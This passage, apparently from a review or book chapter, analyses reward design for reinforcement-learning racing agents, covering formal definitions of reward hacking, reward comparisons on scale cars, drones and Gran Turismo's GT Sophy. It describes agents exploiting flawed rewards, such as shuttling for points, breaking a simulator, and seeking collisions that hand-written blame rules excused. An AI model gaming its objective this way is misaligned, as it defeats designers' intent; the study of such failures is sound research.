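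Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between mistakes in the reward and mistakes in the simulator fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. An agent learns only from the rewards that follow its actions, so if two combinations of reward and simulator produce the same observations and rewards, the agent cannot tell which part contains the mistake.

Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, trained a model racing car to maximise throttle and used the reward to address a simulator problem. Some simulators let the steering jump from one extreme to the other between time steps, which a physical steering mechanism can't do. The group blames this for the rapid slaloming of earlier learned policies on real cars. They added a penalty for steering reversals rather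 than limiting the steering rate in the simulator. The penalty discourages the impossible movement without ruling it out. If it's too small, the agent may still earn more reward by making the reversals, and if it's too large, the car may change direction too slowly in a chicane.

Fixing one fault can also expose another. Dharna and colleagues report that after the StarCraft designers closed the shield loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

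### When a proxy is unhackable

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the proxy reward, and J_true(π) its expected return under the true objective. The proxy is hackable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

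A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never makes the true result worse.

The tie in the boat race doesn't meet this definition, because neither behaviour has the higher proxy return. But suppose a boat sails round the ring for 98 steps and wastes two steps bumping into a wall. It earns 49 − 2 = 47 points and completes 12.25 laps. The shuttling boat earns 50 points and completes no laps, so the reward is hackable. Late braking before a long straight is a subtler example, because at γ = 0.99 it increased the discounted progress but made the lap slower.

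Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, unhackable proxies are extremely rare. Apart from rewards that rank all policies identically, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, in the sense that every policy gets the same return. A small example shows why. Suppose that a lap can end in one of three ways:

| Result | True value | Proxy reward |
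|---|---|---|
| Quick, clean lap | 10 | 10 |
| Slow, clean lap | 9 | 5 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the three results correctly, so it would be unhackable if each available policy always produced the same result. But a policy that drives a quick lap 60% of the time and crashes otherwise has a proxy return of 6, while one that always drives a slow, clean lap has a proxy return of 5. The risky policy's true value is also 6, but the slow policy's is 9. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore chooses the risky policy, although the designers would prefer the slow one.

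The two rewards disagree because they space the values of the outcomes differently. Under the proxy, a slow lap is worth as much as a gamble with a 50% chance of a quick lap. Under the true objective, it's worth as much as a gamble with a 90% chance. Any gamble with a chance between 50% and 90% is therefore better than the slow lap under the proxy but worse under the true objective. To avoid this, the two rewards must agree on the exact odds for this trade-off and every other one the agent can make. Expected return is an average, so an agent can move smoothly between results by changing how often it does each thing. If two non-constant rewards weigh any of these changes differently, some mixture will raise one return and lower the other.

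Potential-based shaping passes this test if the potential is set to zero at the end of each episode, because it then leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A crash penalty chosen by trial and error almost certainly fails, because it would have to match the designers' preferred trade-off between speed and risk exactly.

However, a hackable proxy may still work in practice. The definition treats losing a hundredth of a second the same as a boat never finishing, and the pair of policies that proves a reward hackable may include one that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues also proved that useful unhackable pairs of rewards exist when the set of policies is finite. A looser definition, which requires only that proxy and true returns correlate, admits many more rewards but loses the guarantee.

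### Who is at fault

Some researchers object to the word "hacking". Knox and colleagues write that "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", a common synonym, "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly optimising a flawed reward function. Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about agents trained on the score in the dungeon game NetHack. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of progressing towards the game's goal. They were maximising the feedback they received, which did not indicate that this behaviour was unwanted.

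The objection is right about blame. OpenAI's boat had no information about the race beyond its observations of the game and its score. The team mistakenly assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Blaming the agent could also lead engineers to the wrong fix, because a stronger learning algorithm would probably find the lagoon more reliably.

But the term can be useful without implying blame. Skalse and colleagues define it using only two rewards and a set of policies, with no assumption about what an agent knows or intends. The designers may be entirely responsible for the mismatch it describes.

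Leike and colleagues discuss the complaint that it's unfair to judge an agent by a performance measure it can't observe. They ask how an agent could know that stepping back and forth on one square is a less valid way to earn reward than sailing round the track. They say they chose this setup deliberately, because rewards in real applications may also be wrong, and designers want agents that follow the spirit of an instruction. They also point out that an agent has an incentive to overcome ordinary difficulties, such as a slippery track, because doing so earns more reward, but has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward.

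An agent would therefore need to learn what the designers want from something other than the score. OpenAI suggests demonstrations by human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or human feedback on the agent's attempts.

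## What comparisons of reward functions found on scale cars, a rally game and drones

The effects of a reward are usually less conspicuous than a boat circling in a lagoon. The vehicle gets round the course, but the reward affects how fast it goes, which line it takes and how often it crashes. Researchers can measure these effects by training the same agent several times, changing only the reward. Some racing studies do this, but others change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what the reward contributed.

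### Six rewards for a scale car

*Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan, 2021) compared six rewards on a simulated F1TENTH car. A conventional path follower steered towards a point ahead on the precomputed minimum-curvature path, the route round the track that bends the least. A neural network added a correction to the follower's steering angle so that the car could avoid obstacles, three or four 60 cm squares that the simulator placed at random on each lap. TD3, a standard learning algorithm for continuous commands, trained each network for 100,000 steps.

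In all six versions, a crash cost 1 point and a finished lap earned 1 point. At every other step, the car received one of these added rewards:

- nothing
- distance: 0.5 times the fraction of the lap gained in that step, measured along either the centre line or the minimum-curvature line
- speed along a line: 0.04 · V cos θ − 0.004 · d, where V is the speed, θ the angle between the car and the line, and d the distance from the line, again for either line
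- a steering penalty: −0.01 times the size of the steering angle

The group scaled V by the car's top speed, d by the track width and the steering angle by its maximum. They then tested the cars on an empty track and for 1,000 laps with obstacles.

| Added reward | Lap time, empty track | Lap time, obstacles | Completion rate, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Distance, centre line | 8.5 s | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
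| Distance, minimum-curvature line | 9.6 s | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed along centre line | 9.5 s | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed along minimum-curvature line | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Steering penalty | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, which differ in places from its text. Completion for centre-line distance is 95.8% in the table but 99.9% in the text. According to the conclusion, the car with no added reward crashed least, but the table shows a slightly higher completion rate for speed along the centre line. The difference is one crash against two in 1,000 laps, which is too small to rank the two rewards.

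A designer doesn't always have to give up safety for speed, because some rewards produce cars that are slower and also crash more. With obstacles, the fastest car crashed on 57 laps and the slowest on 2, but the car rewarded for speed along the centre line had the second-fastest time and crashed only once. The car rewarded for distance along the same line was slower and crashed 42 times.

Which of the two fastest cars is better depends on the penalty for a crash. If each crash adds five seconds, as in the RoboRacer competition rule, the faster car's 57 crashes add about 0.3 seconds to its average lap, which is still shorter than the other car's, at 9.1 seconds against 9.4. The two tie when the penalty is about 11 seconds. If a crash ends the race, and each lap carries the same risk, the faster car would complete ten laps only 56% of the time, against 99% for the other.

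On the empty track, the path follower alone took 7.2 seconds. A network that always output a correction of zero would have matched that, so even the best networks lost 1.3 seconds by interfering. Evans and colleagues noticed that all the networks kept the car away from the track edges, which made it turn more sharply and therefore more slowly. They had learned on laps with obstacles, where the follower alone would have been a poor guide. (Follow the Gap, a hand-programmed method that steers into free space, averaged 9.8 seconds with obstacles but completed only 84% of its laps.)

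The group suggests that the distance rewards gave slower laps than the best speed reward because they use only position, not velocity. This explanation is doubtful because, as with Moustafa and Dusparic's reward, speed along the line is close to progress per second. Apart from the small penalty for leaving the line, the two rewards therefore measure almost the same thing, but their sizes differ. The distance reward adds up to 0.5 over a whole lap, while a car at top speed earns that much from the speed reward in 13 steps. The experiment can't separate the effect of the formula from the effect of its weight.

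The hand-tuned weights add to this problem. Evans and colleagues adjusted each one to get high completion rates, so the table compares six tuned results. A poor formula with a well-chosen weight could beat a better formula with a badly chosen one, and tuning for lap time might have produced a different order. To show that one formula is faster at the same level of safety, they would have had to train each with several weights and plot lap time against completion rate. They also seem to have trained only one car per reward, although two training runs with the same reward can turn out quite differently.

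The paper concludes that the minimum-curvature line leads to faster laps. With the speed reward, the line did make laps faster, but the car crashed 56 more times. With the distance reward, the line made the car 1.1 seconds slower on the empty track and 0.1 seconds faster with obstacles, and reduced crashes from 42 to 17. The choice of line probably matters more for the speed reward because that formula penalizes the car for leaving the line.

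### A rally car in the middle of the road

In Evans's experiment the network could change only the steering. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018) gave an agent full control of a car in World Rally Championship 6, a rally game with realistic physics. The agent received the current speed and a small image from the front of the car, and chose among 32 combinations of steering, throttle, brake and handbrake.

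For the reward comparison, the group trained the same network on one track with four formulas. The simplest, from earlier work on another racing game, was

r = v cos α,

where v is the speed and α the angle between the car and the road. With this reward the car could slide along the guard rail, because the rail runs parallel to the road and cos α stays close to 1. The group therefore subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

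r = v (cos α − d).

Hits fell from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre, or from one every 4 seconds to one every 17 seconds, while average speed fell 14%, from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. None of the four rewards penalises collisions, so a collision reduced the car's reward only through the speed it lost and whatever followed from that.

The new term also kept cars away from the racing line. If d is in metres, a car one metre from the middle gets no reward at any speed, and a car further out is penalised more the faster it drives. In the group's main experiment, which used this reward on three tracks, the cars drove smoothly and learned to drift through hairpins with the handbrake, but they did not take bends on the inside. Jaritz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of anticipation in the network and to the car always trying to stay in the centre of the track. The reward explains why the car tried to stay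 in the centre, and the discount factor may have contributed to the lack of anticipation. According to Knox and colleagues, the discount factor was 0.99 with steps of 33 milliseconds, so a reward 3.3 seconds away counted for only 37% of its value.

The other two formulas apply little or no penalty on most of the road. One subtracts nothing until the car is off the road, and the other uses a smooth curve that rises steeply near the edge. Both also produced far fewer hits than the simplest reward. The formula whose penalty starts abruptly did worst of the three distance penalties, and the group suspects that its flat section suits gradient-based learning less well. They compared these versions by hits, so it is unclear whether a car free to use the whole road would have found a better line.

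A later simulator study, *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar*, suggests that measuring progress along the centre line doesn't by itself keep a car there. Its agents were rewarded for that progress and weren't penalised for leaving the line. They used the full width of the track, and two agents that controlled very different cars settled on similar racing lines. But the study tested only one reward function, and its agents observed the car's exact motion instead of an image. The lap-time difference between the two cars is also hard to interpret, because the faster one had electric motors that accelerated better on the straights.

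Jaritz and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Restarting cars at random checkpoints after a crash, instead of at the start of the track, improved exploration by 32% on the snow track and 65% on the mountain track. A researcher who changed both the reward and the restart rule could easily attribute the improvement to the wrong one.

### Gate progress against a planned path

Drone researchers have compared progress with a quite different objective, which is to follow a precomputed trajectory as closely as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* tested three systems on a seven-gate course:

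- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then corrects the drone whenever it strays from the planned position at each moment.
- Contouring control also follows a planned path but chooses its own timing along it.
- The learned policy has no plan and earns reward for reducing the distance to the next gate.

The team designed or trained all three with a simple model of the drone, then tested them on that model with some random variation, in a more realistic simulation, and on a physical drone.

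| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Tracking gave the fastest laps when its model was nearly right but failed completely otherwise. A time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust, so the drone has none left to correct an error. In earlier work, engineers made tracking reliable on a real drone by planning for less thrust than the motors could deliver. It then succeeded every time but took 6.12 seconds a lap.

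The table alone can't show that the objective made the difference, because the learned policy also used a different optimisation method and could train on randomised versions of the drone. The team ran two further tests. In the first, reinforcement learning and the conventional controller both optimised the tracking objective. The learned policy tracked the planned trajectory less accurately than the controller, and both failed in the realistic simulation. In the second, the same learning algorithm trained one policy to track the trajectory and another to maximise gate progress, both without randomisation. Both flew well in the simple simulation, but only the gate-progress policy got through every gate in the realistic one. This is good evidence that the objective mattered, at least on this course.

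The paper describes gate progress as a task-level objective, in contrast to a planned trajectory. Progress is still a proxy for lap time, and the paper lists it as one. The experiment shows that progress was a better proxy than closeness to a fixed plan. The team did not try lap time itself as a reward, so the experiment does not show whether progress was as good.

A gate-progress policy flying a more powerful drone completed all 15 laps of a real-world test and then beat three champion human pilots in time trials. It flew a shorter path than they did and passed closer to the gates. A motion-capture system measured its position almost perfectly, and it reacted faster than a human can, so the win can't be attributed to the reward.

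### Where drones had to fly away from the gate

Rewarding progress toward the next gate worked much worse when obstacles stood in the way. Pasumarti and colleagues tested drones that had trained alone, some with a progress reward and some with rewards only for passing gates and completing laps. On two tracks without obstacles, the progress-trained drones were faster, averaging 4.76 seconds a lap against 5.29 on one track and 5.68 against 6.42 on the other. They then placed obstacles so that the drone had to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. The progress-trained drones completed no laps on either track. The drones trained with gate and lap rewards finished 98% of their three-lap runs on the easier track but none on the harder one.

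The group blames the progress reward for discouraging any movement away from the gate. Each step away does lose reward, but the drone regains it on the way back, so apart from discounting, a detour doesn't reduce the total. A policy that flew round the obstacle would have scored well. Training probably never found one, because the drone loses reward on the first part of the detour and recovers it only by completing the rest. Measuring progress along an unobstructed route, as a progress map does for a car, should remove this difficulty.

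The group trained four kinds of policy, using progress or gate rewards, alone or against another drone, to separate the effect of the reward from that of an opponent. Gate rewards with an opponent performed best, and this result depended on both parts. Training with gate rewards but no opponent led to slower flying on clear tracks, and adding an opponent to progress training often led to more defeats. However, the progress version with an opponent also had a reward for overtaking, so its poor results may come from the difficulty of balancing two frequent rewards.

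Between simulation and physical drones, the policy trained with gate rewards against an opponent lost 0.43 metres a second of average speed, while the policy trained alone with progress rewards lost 0.76. The two policies differed in both their reward and whether they trained with an opponent, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. Each real-world match-up also consisted of only three races.

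### Championship drones

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an autonomous time trial in Abu Dhabi and then a knockout tournament against human champions. It used one onboard camera and no motion capture. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks trained for it with different rewards and named after their best two-lap times. M16 was the fastest, at 16.56 seconds. M23 was the most reliable, succeeding in 88.4% of 43 flights. M17, which won the time trial, succeeded in 5 of 7 flights.

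M16 appears to have trained with the progress reward switched off, while the slower networks had it switched on. It is hard to tell how much this affected speed, because M16 started from M17, which had already learned to fly with a progress reward. Progress may have been useful early in training and unnecessary later. The team also changed the gate size in the simulation, the camera angle and the amount of randomisation. Crashes are just as hard to attribute to the reward, because Bahnam and colleagues traced both of M17's crashes to an overloaded motion sensor.

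*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival drone that planned and tracked trajectories. It came third in the time trial, which fits the earlier finding in favour of gate progress. However, the two teams also used different vision and position-estimation software, so the placings are weak evidence about objectives. In the four-drone race, the planning drone finished second. The Delft drone, which could not detect other drones, flew into one and finished third.

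Small changes to the ending conditions can also alter how a drone flies. *SkyDreamer* (2025) rewards the drone for progress and for passing near the centre of each gate, and penalises fast rotation. With a modified collision condition, the drone learned to climb before accelerating forward instead of heading straight for the gate.

### Scale cars and simulators in 2025 and 2026

Recent scale-car studies often report large gains that are weak evidence about the reward. In *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing*, the learned policy adjusts how far ahead a path follower aims. On a track based on Montreal, the car averaged 33.16 seconds over ten laps with this policy. It took 34.15 seconds with a hand-written rule for the same adjustment and 41.36 seconds with a fixed distance.

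Each controller used the fastest speed plan that let it finish all ten laps. This was 13% faster than the original plan for the learned policy, 10% faster for the hand-written rule and 10% slower for the fixed distance. Multiplying each lap time by its speed factor gives 37.5, 37.6 and 37.2 seconds respectively, so almost all the difference in lap time comes from the speed plans. The learned policy's achievement was to keep the car on the track at a higher speed, and the paper presents the result as evidence of robustness, not as a like-for-like comparison.

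Fixing the completion rate and comparing speeds is a sensible design, and Evans and colleagues could have compared their rewards this way. Ten laps is a short test, though, because a car that finishes 93% of its laps has nearly an even chance of finishing ten in a row. The study also kept its seven-term reward the same throughout and doesn't show which parts of the design matter most. *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing* (2026) has the same limitation. Its policy also adjusts how strongly the car steers, which cut the average lap to 32.85 seconds, but with a plan 16% faster than the original.

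Changing the simulator, like changing the reward, can shift the balance between speed and reliability. *RoboRacer Arena* (2026) compares policies that were trained in different simulators and then drove a physical car. The policy trained in the older F1TENTH simulator had the faster best lap, 11.32 seconds against 12.16, but the one trained in the new simulator was better at completing consecutive laps. The training task also matters. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), an agent trained to overtake succeeded in 87% of attempts, against 56% for an agent trained only to race. That gap reflects the opponents and situations in training as well as any difference in reward.

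*Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* comes closer to testing the reward. Its simulated car earns reward for staying close to a planned trajectory, and it lapped faster when that trajectory was a computed minimum-time drift than when it was the centre line. But the car also observes the upcoming points of the trajectory, so changing the trajectory changed what the car observed as well as its reward. Neither version used a pure progress reward, so the result doesn't contradict the drone experiments.

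The same study removed the reward at the end of the episode, which the paper defines as including both a bonus for a fast lap and a penalty for crashing or rolling over. Over 20 test laps, cars trained with the end reward had more consistent lap times and strayed less to the side. If the team removed both parts together, the improvement could come from either.

The study's headline result, an average time on a kart track, is 55.4 seconds in the text but 45.4 in the table. The table must be right, because only 45.4 fits the reported 10% gain over an earlier learned controller, which averaged 51.2. On the Willow Springs circuit, the new system's best lap was 12 seconds faster than the earlier controller's, but their averages were almost identical, at 197.5 and 197.7 seconds.

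## What Gran Turismo agents did under progress rewards

Between 2021 and 2025, Sony researchers and several university partners published four agents for Gran Turismo. Each agent's main reward was for progress along the centre line, combined with other terms. The papers often describe what the cars did before the team added a term, which shows what a progress reward leaves out, first for a car alone on the track and then for one among opponents.

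### Grinding along the wall

Fuchs and colleagues found that a car trained on progress alone ground along the wall in sharp bends instead of braking. They attribute this to discounting, because their discount factor of about 0.98 makes the agent drive as if the race would last five seconds on average. In the game, the wall also helps guide the car round the bend, and contact slows the car somewhat but doesn't stop it.

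A fixed penalty for touching the wall didn't solve the problem. If it was small, the agent ignored it. If it was large, the agent braked fully and stood still so as not to risk any contact. What worked was a penalty that grows with the square of the speed v:

r = progress − c · v² while the car touches a wall, with c = 0.0005.

The group justifies squaring the speed by the car's kinetic energy, since a car loses more when it hits a wall at higher energy. Another possible reason is that a fixed penalty could still leave a fast car with a net reward for scraping the wall. At ten decisions a second, a car travelling at v metres a second earns 0.1v points for progress at each step. If the fixed penalty were 3 points per step of contact, a car scraping the wall at 50 metres a second would earn 5 − 3 = 2 points per step, while one at 20 metres a second would earn 2 − 3 = −1. A slower car would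 also be penalised more over the same distance because it stays in contact for longer. Scraping along 50 metres of wall would incur a total penalty of 30 points at 50 metres a second and 60 points at 25 metres a second.

An untrained car can't yet avoid the walls, so slowing down a little only lowers its reward. It does best by staying at full speed or, if the collision penalty is high enough, by stopping.

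The squared penalty reverses this. If the formula takes speed in metres a second and progress in metres, a car scraping along the same 50 metres of wall loses 12.5 points at the higher speed and about 6 at half that speed. Braking more therefore reduces the penalty even if the car still hits the wall. The car never gains by stopping, because it still earns more than zero while touching the wall at any speed it can reach. Scraping the wall at 50 metres a second now earns 3.75 points a step instead of 5, so taking the bend cleanly at 40 metres a second, which earns 4, is better.

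With this reward, the agents beat every human player in the time-trial data for three settings. Settings A and C used an Audi race car on different tracks, and setting B used a slower Mazda on the same track as A.

| Setting | Agent | Fastest human | Median human | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1:15.913 | 1:16.062 | 1:22.300 | 52,303 |
| B | 1:39.408 | 1:39.445 | 1:47.259 | 28,083 |
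| C | 2:06.701 | 2:07.319 | 2:13.980 | 52,335 |

After an update changed the game's physics, the group trained again on a version of setting A. The agent's best time was 1:14.686, and the fastest of 71,005 players took 1:14.775.

The agents used the full width of the road, entering bends from the outside, clipping the inside and running wide again, and left very little margin. A top Gran Turismo competitor who raced in two of the settings called the driving very aggressive and said that 999 of 1,000 attempts to copy it would end in the wall. The reward, like the one Brunnbauer and colleagues used, has no term for clearance. When the researchers delayed the agent's reactions by 100 milliseconds without retraining it, the agent braked too late for the sharpest bend, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds.

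### The full reward for GT Sophy

GT Sophy, the agent that Wurman and colleagues built to race against human champions, kept the progress reward and the squared wall penalty. Its reward at each step was a weighted sum of up to eight terms, and the team tuned the weights by hand for each of three tracks. The Circuit de la Sarthe, one of the three, had special rules.

| Term | What the agent receives at each step |
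|---|---|
| Progress | metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off course |
| Off course | −(seconds off course) × speed²; at Sarthe × speed, doubled in the first and last chicanes |
| Wall | −(seconds in contact) × speed² |
| Tyre slip | a deduction for each tyre that slides sideways; not at Sarthe |
| Passing | metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative for metres lost |
| Any collision | −1 for contact with another car |
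| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² for hitting a car in front |
| Unsporting collision | −1 for contact that is probably the agent's fault; only at Sarthe |

A car counts as off course when at least three tyres are out of bounds. The off-course penalty grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 300 km/h is penalised nine times as much per second as one doing 100. Penalties that large made learning unstable, so the team limited the size of the updates to the value estimates. At Sarthe, the fastest track, it also made the penalty proportional to speed rather than to its square.

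Collisions did not end an episode. The code published with the paper treats driving as a task with no natural end and stops each episode after 150 seconds. The only deterrents to collisions were therefore the penalties and the time a car loses in an accident.

GT Sophy's discount factor was 0.9896, which lengthens the imaginary race from about five seconds to nearly ten. This may have changed the braking. The car trained by Fuchs and colleagues braked later than the fastest human, but in time trials against GT Sophy, the humans braked later. Igor Fraga, a former world champion at the game, gained a little time entering most of the difficult corners at Sarthe, but lost more because he couldn't take them as fast. Emily Jones described the same thing at the first turn of another track. A higher discount factor should make a car brake earlier, but the cars, tracks and learning algorithm had also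 changed.

GT Sophy won all three time trials, by 1.5 seconds, 0.2 seconds and 1.8 seconds.

### Following instead of passing

In traffic, an agent rewarded only for progress learned that if an opponent was fast enough, it could stay behind and collect a large reward without risking a serious collision.

The reward gives the agent little reason to risk overtaking. At 50 metres a second, the agent earns 5 metres of reward per step, and with a discount factor of 0.9896, its total future reward is about 480 metres. If overtaking would let it drive 1% faster, it would gain less than 5 metres. A 1% chance of an accident that stops the car for good would cancel that gain.

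The team therefore added the passing reward, which rewards the agent for every metre it gains on an opponent who is no more than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Moving from 40 metres behind an opponent to 20 metres ahead gives a reward of 60 metres times the weight, far more than the 5 metres above. The reward is symmetric, so the agent is penalised by the same amount for every metre it loses. According to Wurman and colleagues, this rules out loops in which the agent repeatedly drops back and catches up, and it encourages the agent to defend its position.

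The program counts a step if the opponent was within range before or after it. If it checked only the position after the step, a car dropping from 39.8 to 40.2 metres behind would not be penalised for that step but would be rewarded for the 0.4 metres it regained on the way back.

Even when the reward counts gains and losses equally, discounting favours earlier gains. An agent that gains 10 metres now and loses them five seconds later is still about 4 metres ahead in discounted reward. GT Sophy tended to take the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes with enough road left for the rival to pass it back by using its slipstream, the pocket of reduced air resistance behind a car. The team lists this among the agent's strategic weaknesses, and the reward may be part of the cause.

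One of the paper's reviewers, the automated-racing researcher Christian Gerdes, made a similar criticism of the version that raced in July 2021. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, he pointed to a race in which three GT Sophy cars fought each other and fell away from the cars ahead. An experienced driver, he argued, would have followed for a while and caught up with the pack. He blamed the passing reward's short time horizon. The team agreed that the agent could not think strategically, but traced the July result to other faults, including bad starts and trouble catching a car 50 to 70 metres in front. That distance is outside the range of the passing reward, although the team's remedy was to change the training situations.

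### Sportsmanship

The hardest part of the objective was to race fairly. Contact between cars is often acceptable, and the game's contact signal doesn't identify who was to blame.

The team first considered training a classifier to assign blame for collisions, but had too few labelled examples, according to Sony AI's blog post *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*. So they wrote rules by hand, based on the data they had and conversations with stewards. Every version left loopholes that let the agent collide with opponents. As the rules became more precise about blame, stewards and test drivers judged the driving much too aggressive.

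A more accurate rule can produce worse behaviour because a rule that assigns blame leaves some collisions unpenalised, and some of those give the agent an advantage. Suppose the rule blames only the car behind. An agent could then cut across a rival's path, be hit from behind and keep the distance it had gained. A steward would penalise that move. The rule may be right about nearly all collisions between human drivers, but training will make the agent seek out the cases where the rule is wrong.

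For the final races, the team penalised the agent for every collision it was involved in. This left no unpenalised collisions for the agent to exploit, but it also penalised the agent for other drivers' mistakes. If a human brakes a fraction of a second earlier than expected, the agent runs into the car in front. The agent can avoid every such risk only by keeping away from other cars. In the review exchange that Nature published, the team reports that an agent with too strong a collision penalty hesitates to pass and gives up its line to let opponents through.

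GT Sophy seems to have gone from too aggressive to too timid. Project lead Peter Wurman told Digital Trends that the team discovered the excessive aggression two weeks before the July race. In the race, the agent was timid, and at Sarthe it slowed down and moved aside for a human driver. The human team won by 86 points to 70. In Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Gran Turismo Sophy*, Wurman says everyone on the project underestimated how hard it would be to get sportsmanship right.

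At Sarthe the team couldn't find a workable setting for the simple penalty, because raising it only made the agent more timid. So they reintroduced fault with the unsporting-collision penalty. It applies when the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or when it's in a collision in a bend, unless the collision started with an opponent running into it. This is another handwritten rule about fault, but a mistake in it does less harm because the ordinary penalty still applies to every collision, including those the rule wrongly excuses.

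In the rematch that October, GT Sophy won by 104 points to 52. At Sarthe it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The improvement can't be credited to the reward alone, because the team had also enlarged the network and changed the training situations and the opponents.

### What happened when the team removed a term

Wurman and colleagues trained more agents with parts of the reward removed or replaced. The lap times are for the Lago Maggiore track, averaged over five training runs. The team scores are from races between two teams of four cars, which split 39 points between them, and each team can score from 10 to 29.

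| Change to the reward | Full reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| No off-course penalty | 114.47 s, 98% of laps within the limits | 115.07 s, 90% within the limits |
| Fixed cost per step in place of progress | 114.47 s | more than 130 s, or no finish |
| No passing reward | 19.73 points | 14.88 points |

Agents trained with the passing reward won about half the points against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, compared with 38% for agents trained without it.

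Removing the off-course penalty made the car break the track limits more often, but it also made the laps 0.6 seconds slower. The paper doesn't explain the slowdown. Part of the reason may be that a car earns no progress while it's off course, so it had less to gain from cutting corners. The penalty may also have made learning easier by keeping the car away from surfaces where it loses grip.

The effect varies by track. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) describes the same change at Sarthe, where corners are easier to cut. Without the penalty, the agent lapped faster there, but the game would have given it 28 seconds of penalties for its shortcuts. Testing only at Maggiore would have suggested that speed and clean driving go together.

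The fixed penalty per step is the traditional way to train for the shortest time. In the version that reviewers first saw, the team wrote that agents trained with this reward never learned to complete the track. That result supports the argument that lap time gives an untrained car too little to learn from, but the test may have been unfair. A penalty per step rewards speed only if the penalty stops when the car finishes the lap, and GT Sophy's published code never marks an episode as finished. If the team kept that setting here, the penalty was the same however the car drove, and no algorithm could have learned to race from it.

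To show the effect of the collision penalties, the paper plots the team score against the number of "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might have earned a penalty. Agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties, and stewards and test drivers found all the reduced versions far too unsporting. The choice of training opponents also affected how agents raced. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and agents that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

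These comparisons rest on few training runs. A reviewer asked for 8 to 16 runs per setting, and the team raised the number from three to five, explaining that each run occupied a PlayStation and a graphics processor for more than ten days.

### Agents that drive by camera

GT Sophy had an exact map of the track and the precise positions of nearby cars. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* replaced these with a 64-by-64-pixel image from the front of the car, along with measurements such as speed and acceleration. During training, only the part of the system that estimates future reward still had the map.

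The agent drove alone. Its reward combined progress with penalties for cutting corners, touching walls, changing the steering angle abruptly and steering back and forth. According to the paper, the wall penalty was meant to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly, which the 2021 agents had learned to do.

The wall penalty and the corner-cutting penalty are each ten times the seconds spent in violation times the speed. Seconds times speed is distance, so if the units match, the car loses ten metres of progress for every metre it drives along a wall or outside the limits. The penalty per metre is the same at any speed. With a fixed penalty per step, the penalty per metre falls as the car goes faster, and with the squared penalty it rises. This agent's success suggests that the square isn't essential, as long as driving faster doesn't reduce the penalty per metre.

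The penalty for steering back and forth can reach 5 points, as much as the car earns in one step at 50 metres a second. It is supposed to apply when two successive steering changes are both larger than about 0.8 degrees and go in opposite directions. As printed, the formula never applies the penalty, because it requires both changes to be greater than a positive number and to have opposite signs. It should presumably use the size of each change, ignoring its sign, when checking whether the change is large enough.

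The group tested the agent on three combinations of car and track, each with lap times from more than 130,000 players. Across 500 laps per combination, the agent beat the fastest human in 94% of laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and 100% at Spa. It drove closer to the track limits than the best players did. In one chicane at Monza, it hardly slowed down and gained 0.24 seconds on the fastest human.

*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) added opponents. Its reward has eight terms: the five from the solo agent, a reward for overtaking, a fixed penalty for touching another car and a penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed. None of the terms depends on who is to blame. The overtaking reward covers the same range as GT Sophy's, but the printed formula checks only whether the opponent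 is in range after the step, a gap that GT Sophy's version closed. An agent could gain very little from this gap, since a car dropping back at 5 metres a second would leave at most half a metre uncounted, and the paper reports no sign that the agent exploited it.

Each test race lasted four laps, with the agent starting last of 20 cars and the game's built-in drivers in the other 19. A former world champion and an experienced player each drove the same races three times for comparison. The agent won by larger margins than either of them in Tokyo and at Spa. At Sarthe, it beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did.

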